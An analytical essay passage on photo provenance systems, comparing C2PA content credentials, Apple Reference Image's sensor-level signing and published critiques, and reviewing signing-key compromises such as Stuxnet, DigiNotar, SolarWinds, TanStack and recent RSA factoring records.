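High confidence here means that the file is the one somebody signed and that its assertions have not changed since. Young and colleagues would vouch for the assertions' accuracy only when Microsoft had both generated and signed the image online.

If the misleading manifest on the images in Nemecek and colleagues' experiment had come from a signer on the trust list, it would have passed by the first route, and the validator would have stopped before it looked for the AI watermark. The 60 combinations also don't include a file whose attached manifest matches but whose watermark leads to a stored manifest that doesn't. A forger might produce such a file by re-signing an altered AI image. Young and colleagues do discuss forgers who re-sign images with stolen certificates, among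 other attacks that make fake media look real or real media look fake. Their main remedy is to keep the trust list up to date.

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. When a watermark leads to a manifest that doesn't match, the image has changed since signing, but the validator can't determine whether somebody shrank it or swapped a face. Displaying the old manifest beside the new picture could make the original signer seem to vouch for a forger's change. A matching fingerprint carries the same risk, because a small edit can alter a picture's meaning without altering its fingerprint. Young and colleagues would give these weaker results to forensic investigators, who can treat them as leads. They acknowledge that the public would then see provenance for fewer files.

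### Why the cloud ranks above the camera

The study also ranks signers by where they sign. In a data centre, the administrators who run the signing service have good reason to run it honestly, and outsiders can't easily reach the program that writes the manifest. On a laptop, the owner is the administrator and can replace or modify any program, including that one. A security chip may stop the owner from copying the private key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the chip to sign something false.

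Young and colleagues consider ordinary PCs especially hard to secure. Phones are better because Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the built-in restrictions and can report whether the expected program is running unmodified. Young and colleagues also conclude that a conventional offline device cannot support high-confidence results, and that cameras need protected hardware.

This is a problem for the case as a whole. An AI company can sign in the cloud because its pictures originate there, but a photographer in Ukraine needs a signature from the device in hand, possibly with no connection. Signatures would do most to defend genuine footage in situations like the photographer's. Young and colleagues want certificates to state how secure the signing device was, and C2PA (2025), in a reply to critics, explains that its accreditation programme now records this security level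 in each certificate. There was still no guidance on how to show the level to viewers when the Microsoft study appeared.

### Unknown signers and missing manifests

If trust in content rests on trust in the signer, a signature from a stranger does little, and most witnesses to a flood or a shooting are strangers. C2PA agrees that readers learn something useful from the credential of a publisher they know, but may learn almost nothing from one with an unfamiliar name.

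Supporters reply that the camera's certificate can vouch for the device even if nobody knows its owner, and that a known organisation can check a stranger's footage and sign it. C2PA gives the example of a human rights group that receives a video of police violence, verifies it, removes the details that identify the person who filmed it, and passes it on with its own credential. This seems right to me, but the witness has to rely on a reputation that the organisation has already earned. It also doesn't help with an audience that distrusts the organisation. Quinn cites a 2024 survey across 47 markets in which only 40% of people said they trusted most news.

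Missing manifests are the more serious problem. In the Uravation figures, only 5.8% of the checks involved an image with C2PA data. People probably use such a tool on pictures they already doubt, so the figure for all images could be quite different. But C2PA itself says that platforms routinely remove or corrupt manifests when they resize and recompress files.

This weakens the protection against impersonation in particular. Suppose that a broadcaster signs everything, that 90% of the clips circulating under its logo are genuine, and that no forger can sign in its name. If a share k of the genuine clips keep their manifests, then

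P(genuine | no manifest) = 0.9 × (1 − k) / (0.9 × (1 − k) + 0.1)

If 99% of genuine clips carry a manifest, a clip without one has only an 8% chance of being genuine, so a missing manifest is a strong warning. If 50% carry one, the chance is 82%. If only 6% do, it is 89%, barely below the 90% assumed before checking for a manifest, and the broadcaster would again have to tweet denials of fake clips.

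C2PA proposes recovering lost manifests through watermarks and fingerprints, but this conflicts with Microsoft's advice. Once a platform has recompressed a picture, the recovered manifest no longer matches the file, and Young and colleagues would rather not show it to the public. The two positions are compatible only if platforms check the manifest on upload, preserve it, and sign a new one for the recompressed version. Young and colleagues encourage platforms to preserve the details of edits and to explore adding manifests of their own.

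Some publishers don't want to wait. According to IPTC, Angela Pacienza of *The Globe and Mail* urged media organisations at the Toronto conference to take the lead themselves. A newsroom can preserve manifests on its own website, as Suspilne is trying to do, but the people most likely to see a fake with its logo may be elsewhere.

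## The case for signing inside the camera

A stranger who photographs a flood usually has no reputation for readers to go on. Some engineers think the camera can make up for that by signing each picture as it takes it. If the camera's owner cannot interfere, they argue, readers can accept that the picture is a real photograph without knowing anything about the photographer. This idea is old, and it is more ambitious than C2PA, which is meant only to let readers know who is vouching for a picture.

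### Friedman's trustworthy camera

An expert who doubted a film photograph could compare the print with the negative and look for physical tampering. A digital camera produces no negative. In 1993, Gary Friedman of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed a substitute in *The Trustworthy Digital Camera*.

The proposed camera produces an ordinary image file and a separate signature file for each picture. A tamper-resistant chip makes the signature by hashing the image file and signing the hash with the camera's private key. The manufacturer puts that key into the chip at the factory and prints the matching public key on the camera body, where it can also serve as the serial number. Anyone can then check a picture with free software.

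Friedman wanted every camera to have its own key. If they all shared one, a single theft would make them all obsolete. The manufacturer could also destroy its copy of each private key after building the camera, so that nobody could steal it from the files. In *Digital camera with image authentication*, a later patent application, Parker, Parulski and Rabbani (2006) went further and had the camera generate its own keys.

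Friedman's aim was fairly modest, despite the subtitle "restoring credibility to the photographic image". Friedman wrote that people would always be able to lie with a photograph by using false perspective or a misleading caption. The camera would only stop personal computers from making doctored photographs more common. Friedman anticipated that someone could cheat the camera by altering a photograph, printing it and taking a close-up of the print. The camera would therefore record the lens's focusing distance in a coloured border around the picture, and the signature would cover the border too. A harbour view with a focusing distance of half a metre would look suspicious.

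Friedman also made clear that a signature from the camera is as reliable as one from the manufacturer, who built the chip and chose the key. In the authentication logic, this means assuming that the manufacturer is an authority on what its cameras recorded. Apple's design, 33 years later, depends on the same assumption.

### Why signing the finished file may be too late

Friedman's camera signs the image file as it leaves the camera. In a modern phone, software has already processed the picture heavily by then. A typical sensor measures only one colour at each pixel (red, green or blue), and software estimates the other two from the neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. For a 48-megapixel picture, that means 48 million measured values and 96 million estimated ones. The software also corrects for the lens, adjusts brightness and contrast, and compresses the result.

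In a technical post of 15 September 2026, Apple (2026) argues that a signature at the end of this process comes too late, because an attacker can feed false pixel data into the connection between the sensor and the rest of the phone, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it. Either way, the false picture gets a valid signature.

Signing the raw sensor values would defeat both attacks, but raw values have to be processed before anyone can view them as a picture. If the phone does the processing, an attacker who controls the phone can alter the picture at that stage. In Apple's solution, the sensor signs the raw values and Apple's servers process them, out of reach of anyone who has tampered with the phone.

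| What the attacker does | If the phone signs the finished file | If the sensor signs the raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the picture after signing | The check fails | The check fails |
| Takes over the operating system and edits the picture before it becomes a finished file | The check passes | The check fails, because the sensor has already signed |
| Feeds in false pixels between the sensor and the processor | The check passes | The check fails, because the false pixels have no sensor signature |
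| Points the camera at a screen | The check passes | The check passes, unless something else catches it |

These are the results if each design works as intended.

The split also helps photographers who need a trustworthy signature but have no connection, a problem Young and colleagues left open. With Apple's system, the phone can get the first signature offline and the second from the cloud later.

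Apple's broader complaint about C2PA is that its records begin after capture and that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed by the viewer. This is largely right, since anyone looking at a cropped photograph has to trust that the editing program checked the original. But C2PA can record who edited a picture and who published it, and Apple's system records neither. In *Apple Reference Image -v- C2PA*, the notes to a photography podcast, Busschots (2026) concludes that Apple solved a "subtly different problem" and that there is room for both systems.

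### From the sensor to the reference image

Apple Reference Image arrived with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. Two other accounts fill in details of the design. One is by Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch (Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*), and the other is by Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*, an article on a Swiss site about Apple products. The process runs as follows:

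1. On the production line, each sensor generates its own pair of keys when it first starts up. It never releases the private key, and Apple certifies the public one. A factory record links the sensor to the Secure Enclave, the security chip in the same phone.
2. When the photographer selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts. This is a secure boot, which means that the hardware checks the sensor's software before running it. In this mode the software cannot change the pixels.
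3. The photographer takes the picture. The sensor signs the pixel values, its own metadata and an earliest possible time for the photograph before any of this leaves the sensor.
4. The Secure Enclave signs the few details that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the digital zoom and the focal length. These details can't alter the pixel values.
5. The phone adds a latest possible time from Apple's timestamp service and keeps everything together as a "digital negative". The photographer can leave it on the phone indefinitely or pass it on undeveloped.
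6. If the photographer chooses to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple built for processing personal data. They check both signatures, confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone, and use a neural network to score how closely the data resemble the output of a real sensor.
7. The servers demosaic the picture, adjust its tones and compress it to a JPEG. Apple's signing service then signs the JPEG. Every user's reference images carry the same Apple signature.

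That final signature combines RSA with ML-DSA, a newer scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026).

The photographer has an ordinary photograph, which anyone can edit, and a reference image to compare it with. If someone paints the lifeboat out of the ordinary version of pier.jpg, it still appears in the reference image. Subtler edits may be harder to spot. The reference image gets only basic processing, so Rechsteiner expects it to look less brilliant than a normal iPhone photograph. A viewer who notices a darker sky in one version has to decide whether an editor or the phone's usual software darkened it.

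After development, the negative moves to the folder of deleted photos, and the phone erases it 30 days later unless the photographer restores it. Once the negative is gone, nobody can check the sensor's signature on it, so people have to trust that Apple's servers checked the signature properly.

### Apple's three requirements

Apple's first requirement, which it calls "semantic authenticity", is that a reference image must faithfully show what the sensor captured and that the public must be able to verify every step from the raw pixels to the finished picture. Apple therefore lets outside experts examine the software that develops the negatives, according to a passage from Apple quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Rechsteiner adds that a tamper-proof public log records each version of the software that Apple puts into use. The requirement's name overstates the guarantee a little,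 because "semantic" suggests that the system protects a picture's meaning, and a faithful record of sensor data can still give a false idea of what happened.

The second requirement is resilience to compromise. An attacker must not be able to produce a false reference image by tampering with the sensor, using common cryptographic attacks or running software that removes the phone's built-in restrictions. If a false image is produced anyway, Apple must be able to revoke it, and can revoke either that image alone or every image from the same sensor. Each sensor has its own key, as Friedman also wanted, which limits the damage from a stolen key to one phone. But revoking every image from a sensor would also revoke the genuine ones, and the phone's owner may have had nothing to do with the fraud.

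The third requirement is privacy. An outsider must not be able to tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, and nobody, including Apple, should see what is in them. Apple's common signature lets a photographer working under a hostile government publish a reference image without attaching a name or device number. Apple warns that C2PA records, by contrast, can tie pictures to a device or a person. WITNESS has also published a report on the surveillance risks of C2PA's credentials.

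Privacy and revocation conflict to some extent. To revoke every picture from one sensor, Apple presumably needs some record that connects those pictures, even if outsiders can't read it. Before the launch, PhoneArena's *iOS 27 could deliver a new iPhone camera feature* reported that Apple would receive some sensor information and metadata but not the photograph. The promise that outsiders can't link two pictures therefore doesn't mean that Apple can't. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised a similar worry, because the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

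### What the guarantee covers

Apple guarantees that a reference image is "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera", and that the camera took it between two known times. If the hardware works as designed, the image can't have come straight from an AI image generator or been retouched. This is valuable evidence for a photographer when people claim that a genuine picture of a flood was made with AI.

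The verification does not cover who took the picture, where, or what the caption says. Gregory approves of leaving location out, because location data can be inaccurate and endanger the photographer. But the omission means someone can publish a reference image of a flooded pier in one town as a flood in another. The system also cannot detect a staged scene, as iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) points out.

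Apple's marketing is less precise than its technical account. In the press release for the new phones, Apple (2026) tells users that they can "prove the authenticity of a photo", but no sensor can do that in the everyday sense of "authenticity". In the technical post, Apple describes the goal as a picture that corresponds to "the scene that was actually photographed". If that scene was a laptop displaying an AI-generated flood, the reference image would still meet this goal.

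### How much depends on Apple

Apple certifies the sensors' keys, runs the timestamp service, develops the negatives, signs the results and decides what to revoke. C2PA spreads these jobs among many companies, and its users can add authorities of their own. Apple's arrangement has the advantage that a careless manufacturer can't weaken the system for everyone else. But a viewer who distrusts Apple has no other authority to rely on, and a government that wanted a genuine picture revoked would need to pressure only one company.

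Friedman's warning about shared keys also applies to the last step, because a thief who gained control of Apple's signing service could produce false reference images that looked no different from anyone else's. The design moves the risk of a shared key to Apple's servers without removing it. That may well be worthwhile, since Apple can guard a data centre far better than a phone that anyone can buy and take apart.

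Apple keeps one part of the system secret, the AI model that uses sensor data to score each picture and keep a running score for each sensor. If a sensor's pictures drift too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke them all. Gregory considers the secrecy defensible because forgers could use the details to avoid detection. But experts can examine the yes or no that a signature check gives, while they have to take the model's probability on trust. Photographers who thought a score was wrong would find it hard to prove, especially after their phones had erased the negatives.

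In a report published by Apple (2026), an independent auditor examined Apple's controls over the system that sets up its Private Cloud Compute servers. The audit covered the year to 30 April 2026, before Reference Image launched, so it is only indirect evidence of how well Apple runs the new feature.

### Gregory's assessment and the limits on use

Gregory has long wanted something like this. About fifteen years ago, WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group that develops privacy software, started building tools for trustworthy capture, partly because people kept dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. They argued for a "proof mode" on every camera and approached Apple around 2016. Gregory has also worked on C2PA's analysis of the harms its standard might cause, so the praise doesn't come from an opponent of the rival approach.

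Gregory considers Apple's method of capture the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. Gregory also welcomes the separation of trust from identity and the ability to respond when something goes wrong. One open question is whether the secret fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens and prints, as specialist capture apps have done for some time. Apple doesn't specify this in its technical post. The developers in InfoQ's report raised the same problem.

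No one seems to have independently tested Reference Image yet, so this praise applies only to its design. Researchers would need to try to extract a sensor's key, feed in false pixels and fool the scoring model before anyone could be confident that the phones work as designed.

Few people can use the feature so far. It works only with the main camera on the two Pro models, and the photographer has to turn it on in the settings and select the mode before taking the picture. Someone who films a sudden explosion in the normal way can't add a sensor signature afterwards. At launch, the feature was unavailable in China, and people in the European Union could develop and view reference images but not capture them with the new phones. Viewers need an Apple device running a 2026 operating system. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, expects adoption to take time because people need new hardware and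 must choose to use the mode, but said Apple's entry into the field was significant (Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026)).

Slow adoption limits how many pictures the system can help with, but a reference image can still be strong evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose half of the doubtful pictures reaching an editor are genuine photographs and half are AI-generated. If 1% of the genuine ones come with a reference image, and forgers get one for 0.01% of the fakes, a picture with a reference image has a 99% chance of being genuine. A picture without one still has almost exactly a 50% chance. If photographing a screen were easy enough for forgers to get reference images for 0.5% of the fakes, the chance that a picture with a reference image is genuine would fall from 99% to 67%.

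## The case that current credentials mislead

Apple's engineers faulted C2PA for starting its records too late. Other critics think the records can do harm because people believe them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a file altered after signing can still pass C2PA's checks. Golaszewski and colleagues warn that adopting the system too early could make misinformation worse. They call C2PA promising, but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

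A check that usually works could still leave people worse off. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 signed photographs, 20 of which have a false location. If editors phone every photographer, and a call exposes a false location 80% of the time, four false locations get through. Now suppose the newsroom's software displays a green tick beside each location, so the editors skip half the calls at random. Ten of the 20 photographs with false locations get a call, which exposes eight. The other ten get no call, so 12 get through in all, three times as many as before.

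### Testing C2PA against five goals

Most of the eleven researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One is at the US National Security Agency, and another, Neal Krawetz, runs a photo-forensics service and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021. The researchers examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators, and version 0.1 of C2PA's programme for certifying products.

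The team began with a formal analysis of the protocols. In this kind of analysis, researchers describe what each participant sends and expects to receive, and assume an attacker who can intercept, replay and replace messages but cannot break the cryptography. A program, here the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, then searches for every essentially different way a validator could accept a manifest. If the camera and the validator hold different values for a field in any of those cases, the protocol does not guarantee that they agree on it. According to UMBC's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the announcement of a talk the team gave that February, the camera and the validator always agree on the assertions but can disagree about the trusted timestamp.

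The team also ran sample images through public validators and took test photographs with a Google Pixel 10, because a formal model of the specification can't show what real software does.

Golaszewski and colleagues judge that C2PA fails to meet two security goals they identified in its specifications and three more that they think every provenance system needs.

| Goal | What it requires | Who set it | Why C2PA fails, according to the team |
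|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the manifest | C2PA | Validators need not check for revoked certificates |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to bytes outside the exclusion range | C2PA | The same |
| Timestamp agreement | Signer and validator agree on the time | The team | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict | The team | Certified validators contradict each other |
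| Strong file integrity | Validators detect changes to any byte | The team | Nobody can detect changes inside the exclusion range |

The first two verdicts sound worse than they are, because a forger needs a stolen or misused key to defeat those goals. Without one, painting the lifeboat out of pier.jpg still breaks the file hash, as C2PA intends. In February the team itself said that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. The April verdict is harsher because it covers attackers who have such a key. That weakness is serious, but narrower than a general inability to detect tampering.

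The other three failures are different, because an attacker can exploit them without any key at all.

### Why some bytes go unhashed

The file hash has to skip the manifest that contains it. A JPEG is a sequence of labelled segments, and the manifest sits in the ones labelled APP11. The hash skips those segments entirely, including their labels and lengths. PNG and TIFF files need similar exclusions.

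An example in version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (C2PA, 2026) has an exclusion range that starts at byte 9,960 and runs for 4,213 bytes. The hash covers everything outside this range. The signed manifest records the range's start and length, so an attacker can't widen it without invalidating the signature.

C2PA lists the bytes to leave out of the hash because, according to its implementation guidance, listing the bytes to protect turned out to be unsafe. An attacker could add material outside the protected ranges and change what viewers saw, while the hash still matched. With an exclusion list, any addition outside the excluded bytes changes the hash.

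The manifest's gap often contains padding, a run of zeros that reserves space for the manifest, and an attacker could replace the zeros with other data. C2PA therefore requires validators using its recommended hashing method for JPEGs to reject the file if this gap contains anything except the manifest and proper padding.

Privacy is the other reason for gaps in what the hash covers. Cameras usually write a GPS position into a JPEG's ordinary metadata, known as EXIF, which sits outside the manifest. A photographer may want to delete the position before publishing, and if the hash covered it, deleting it would break the signature. Version 2.2, released in May 2025, allowed signers to leave ordinary metadata out of the hash. But if they do, anyone else can replace the position without breaking the signature.

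### A false location on a Pixel photograph

Golaszewski and colleagues overwrote the GPS coordinates in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which puts GPS data in an exclusion range, and left the rest of the file alone. The file hash still matched because it had never covered those bytes, and the signature on the claim was unchanged. ProofMode Verify, a validator that C2PA has certified, didn't detect the change and displayed the false location.

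A deceiver could edit the location on a Pixel photograph to match a false caption. This weakens one of the better arguments for signed records, that a reliable location would expose a false caption like the one on the Tianjin video.

C2PA has a technical defence, because under its rules a signer doesn't vouch for a location in ordinary metadata. Google therefore never said where the photograph was taken. C2PA also advises signers to hash ordinary metadata where possible and to copy any values they can vouch for into an assertion. These are only recommendations, and UMBC reported that the Pixel 10 complies with the specification. But a viewer who sees a location in the same window as a valid credential has little reason to suspect that the signature doesn't cover the location. Google (2025) says it aims to separate media with "verifiable proof of how it was made" from media without it, and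 the altered photograph would fall in the first group.

C2PA already has most of what is needed to protect a location from tampering while still letting people remove it. The camera could put the position in a separate assertion. Because the claim contains only the assertion's hash, a later editor can delete the assertion and record the deletion, and the camera's signature will still verify. The editor can't substitute a different position. Someone could recover the deleted position by hashing likely coordinates until one matched, but the camera can prevent this by adding 16 or 32 random bytes to the assertion before hashing it. For this to work, validators would have to display only the signed copy of the location. Golaszewski and colleagues propose a different solution, which uses additional signatures.

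### Validators that contradict each other

In tests, several widely used validators sometimes disagreed about whether an image was valid, and some disagreed about whether it was AI-generated. In one published example, Adobe's Inspect tool accepted an AI image that a researcher had tricked a Nikon camera into signing, while the validator Verifieddit rejected it. C2PA had certified both tools, and neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

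C2PA's rules on versions make it likely that validators will sometimes disagree. A manifest doesn't have to state which version of the specification it follows, and a validator has to support only one version. A validator that doesn't support a field may process the rest of the manifest as though the field were absent. Suppose a future version adds a field for recording that AI filled in part of a picture. An up-to-date validator would display it, while an older one could show the same picture with no mention of AI, and both would be following the rules. C2PA advises developers to tell users when their software has processed only part of a manifest, but doesn't require it.

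That case wouldn't breach the team's consistency goal, which covers only validators with the same version and trust lists. The team blames actual breaches on overly permissive rules, such as letting validators ignore malformed fields, and on unclear instructions for deciding which manifest in a file is the active one. A reader with two contradictory verdicts would struggle to tell which explanation applied.

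### What certification checks

C2PA opened its conformance programme in June 2025. *Raising the bar for trust*, a post from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, describes more than a year of work on security levels, testing protocols and guidance.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that in version 0.1 of the programme, companies largely reported their own compliance, and nobody examined a product's source code or tested how it behaved. The programme also set no security requirements for validators, which may be why two certified ones could give different results for the Nikon image.

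The team wants independent security audits, which would probably catch careless software but wouldn't have caught the Pixel's GPS problem, because the fault lies in what the C2PA specification permits. C2PA lists the Pixel 10 at its highest assurance level, and since the phone follows the specification, an auditor who compared the two would have had to pass it.

### The danger to photographers

Privacy groups worry more about how much manifests disclose than about what they fail to protect. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, notes that cameras and software can automatically record precise locations and details about creators. People can redact some kinds of information but not others. C2PA concedes in its own assessment of harms that redacted information may remain accessible and that use of the tools could lead to human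 rights violations. Photographers can leave C2PA switched off, but the missing record may then count against their pictures.

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* describes seven ways this could go wrong. About thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), an account of the launch. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes one scenario at length. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because distributors require it, and enters a name and email address during installation. By default, the software attaches those details to every exported file. Months later, the filmmaker records a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press-freedom group abroad, unaware that the file contains the filmmaker's name.

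The filmmaker is invented, but nothing in the scenario requires an attack or a bug. The same is true of some of the other risks that Masnick quotes:

- A government could require journalists to register their identity before they can publish with credentials. C2PA wouldn't have to change its specification to make this possible.
- A state could collect an activist's published manifests and map the activist's movements from months of times and places, even if no single picture disclosed anything sensitive.
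- Someone who checks a credential may leave a record of having looked at it.

WITNESS helped develop the standard and generally supports transparency rules for AI, so it is asking for safeguards, not for C2PA to stop.

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes safeguards ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer wants to show an affiliation with a news agency such as Reuters, but the agency would rather not be able to identify the photographer, in case a government forces it to. On the Pixel 10, according to a daily.dev summary of Google's announcement, no two photographs share a public key, so nobody can use the keys to link them. Separate keys wouldn't help the filmmaker, whose software adds a name, or stop anyone from linking pictures by time and place.

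The security and privacy objections also conflict. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to protect the entire file, but if it did so by hashing every byte of metadata, a photographer in danger couldn't remove a location without invalidating the signature. Any fix has to let people delete the location but not falsify it.

### What C2PA and Google have changed

Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification include some of their suggested changes. The first Pixel 10 software left EXIF data out of the signed claims altogether, but according to their April summary, the GPS position is still in an exclusion range.

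Version 2.3 partly addresses one of the team's complaints by letting a manifest record which version it follows, but this is optional and validators can ignore it. Version 2.3 also has validators issue a notice when a file has exclusion ranges beyond the one for the manifest. The notice could warn people about the Pixel's GPS data if the software shows it to them. Security doesn't seem to have been the main purpose of the release, since C2PA gives most prominence to live video, additional file types and a clearer editing history.

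Version 2.4 followed in April 2026, and the team says it addresses none of their concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the study.

### Whether repairs would be enough

Most of the faults look repairable. C2PA could require revocation checks, tie timestamps more tightly to what they date, make signers put locations in assertions, and pay for audits. None of this needs new cryptography. The team describes C2PA's existing cryptographic methods as battle-tested and blames the way the specification combines them. But a stricter validator would also reject some genuine files.

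The claim that the whole approach misleads is harder to establish. Krawetz pointed out in slides for a 2024 IPTC event that metadata depends on the honesty of whoever inserts it, and fixing the specification won't change that. Golaszewski and colleagues add that C2PA's promoters, including Adobe in a promotional video, have sometimes overstated what it delivers. If people take a credential as proof that a picture is true, even a flawless credential could mislead them.

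But even if people over-trust credentials, they may be better off with them than without. In the newsroom example, editors who skipped half their calls let through 60% of the false locations. If C2PA closed the GPS gap and false locations fell from 20 to six, the same careless editors would let through three or four, slightly fewer than the careful editors who had no credentials. If false locations fell only to ten, they would let through six, and the newsroom would be worse off than it was without credentials.

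## Whether signing keys can be kept safe and withdrawn in time

Golaszewski and colleagues' harshest conclusions about C2PA assume an attacker who has a stolen or misused key. Their importance depends on how often keys are stolen or misused and how quickly anyone can fix the problem. Readers of pier.jpg can conclude that a Lumen camera made the signature only if nobody else could have used the key.

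Ellison and Schneier described most of the difficulties in *Ten Risks of PKI* (2000), when businesses were first buying certificates. (PKI, or public-key infrastructure, is the system of keys, certificates and authorities.) They pointed out that people keep private keys on ordinary computers, where viruses can reach them. A tamper-resistant device protects a key better, but an infected computer might still get the device to sign something its owner never intended.

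They also objected to vendors' use of the word "non-repudiation". Cryptographers used it to mean that nobody could forge a signature by breaking the algorithm. Vendors gave it a legal meaning, and under laws in Utah and Washington the owner of a certified key was responsible for anything signed with it, no matter who or what had used the key. Someone who bought goods by phone with a credit card had more protection, because the merchant had to prove a disputed charge.

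A mathematically valid signature can mislead people about the signer in at least four ways, all of which have happened. Someone may have stolen the key, an authority may have certified the wrong party's key, an honest signer may have received altered input, or someone may have calculated the private key from the public one.

### A stolen key: Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It hid itself on Windows computers by installing drivers, which are programs that run with very high privileges. Windows checks who signed a driver before loading it, and Stuxnet's drivers had valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. The certification authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate in July 2010. Within days, researchers found a related driver with a signature from a second Taiwanese company, JMicron.

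Some researchers suspected a physical break-in because the two companies had offices in the same science park, but nobody has publicly established how the keys got out. The security company Symantec estimated that the worm had infected about 100,000 computers by that September, most of them in Iran.

A thief can copy a signing key without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft. Realtek could keep signing its own drivers while someone else used its key to sign Stuxnet's.

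### A certificate for the wrong party: DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certification authority that all the main web browsers trusted. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took control of its servers and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. The intruder didn't need Google's private key, because they could create a new pair of keys and have DigiNotar's system certify that the public one was Google's.

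Somebody then used the certificate to intercept connections to Google from Iran. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered it, almost all of them Iranian. DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion in July and quietly revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed this one. A Gmail user in Iran was able to expose it in late August because Google's Chrome browser had a built-in record of the keys Google really used. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their trust lists, so browsers also stopped trusting its genuine customers' certificates. The company went bankrupt in September.

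Ellison and Schneier asked whether a certification authority is an authority on what its certificates contain. DigiNotar knew nothing special about Google, but browsers accepted its certificates for any website, so a break-in at one small company endangered everyone. C2PA's arrangement is similar, because the trust model in version 2.0 of its specification requires all validators to recognise every authority on C2PA's list. One careless authority could presumably give a forger a "Lumen L1" certificate that every validator would accept.

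### An honest signer with altered input: SolarWinds and TanStack

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had malware on the machine that built new versions of Orion. The malware waited for a build to start, replaced one file of source code with a version containing a back door, and restored the original when the build finished. SolarWinds then signed the result as it signed every other release. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates, and the attackers used the back door to get into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

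SolarWinds did sign the program in this case, so guarding the key more closely would not have helped. In the terms of the authentication logic, SolarWinds said X but did not believe X, because it didn't know what was in the program.

Software engineers have since promoted build provenance, a signed record of which source code and which automated process produced a program. It is the software equivalent of a C2PA manifest. One standard for it is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript tools, with valid provenance records. SLSA (2026) describes the attack in three steps:

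1. The attacker submitted a proposed change to TanStack's code on GitHub. An automated check ran the proposed code with the main project's privileges.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable components that TanStack's release process would load later.
3. When the release process loaded them, the files searched the computer's memory for a token, a temporary credential that identified the process to a signing service. The attacker used the token to sign and publish the malicious packages.

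According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The provenance records correctly named the builder, the source repository and the release process, so a user who checked all three against the expected values would have found nothing wrong. But both release runs ended with the status "failure", and SLSA argues that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

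TanStack's records met SLSA's Level 2. Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache, because it requires builds to be isolated from each other and from the signing credentials. Three weeks later, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account, inserted malicious code and had the company's own release process build it. Isolation doesn't help with that attack, because the code was malicious before the build began. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found valid provenance on at least 32 infected packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

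SLSA recommends that independent parties rebuild important programs from the same source code and compare the results. This can reveal that a build was tampered with, but not that the source code itself is malicious. Photographers have no real equivalent, because nobody can go back and retake a picture of a flooded pier. The closest substitute is a picture taken by someone else who was there.

### A key broken by computation

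An RSA key is safe only while nobody can factor the number in it, and people keep getting better at factoring. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave the factors of an 896-bit number, found using Anthropic's Claude. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

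The best general method for factoring such numbers is the number field sieve. The work it needs for a number N grows roughly as

```
work(N) = exp( 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )
```

Scaling up from Weis's 30 GPU-years gives rough estimates of the computing time needed to break longer keys. The estimates leave out memory and other practical obstacles, which get worse as keys get longer.

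| Key length | Work compared with 896 bits | Approximate GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | 1 trillion |

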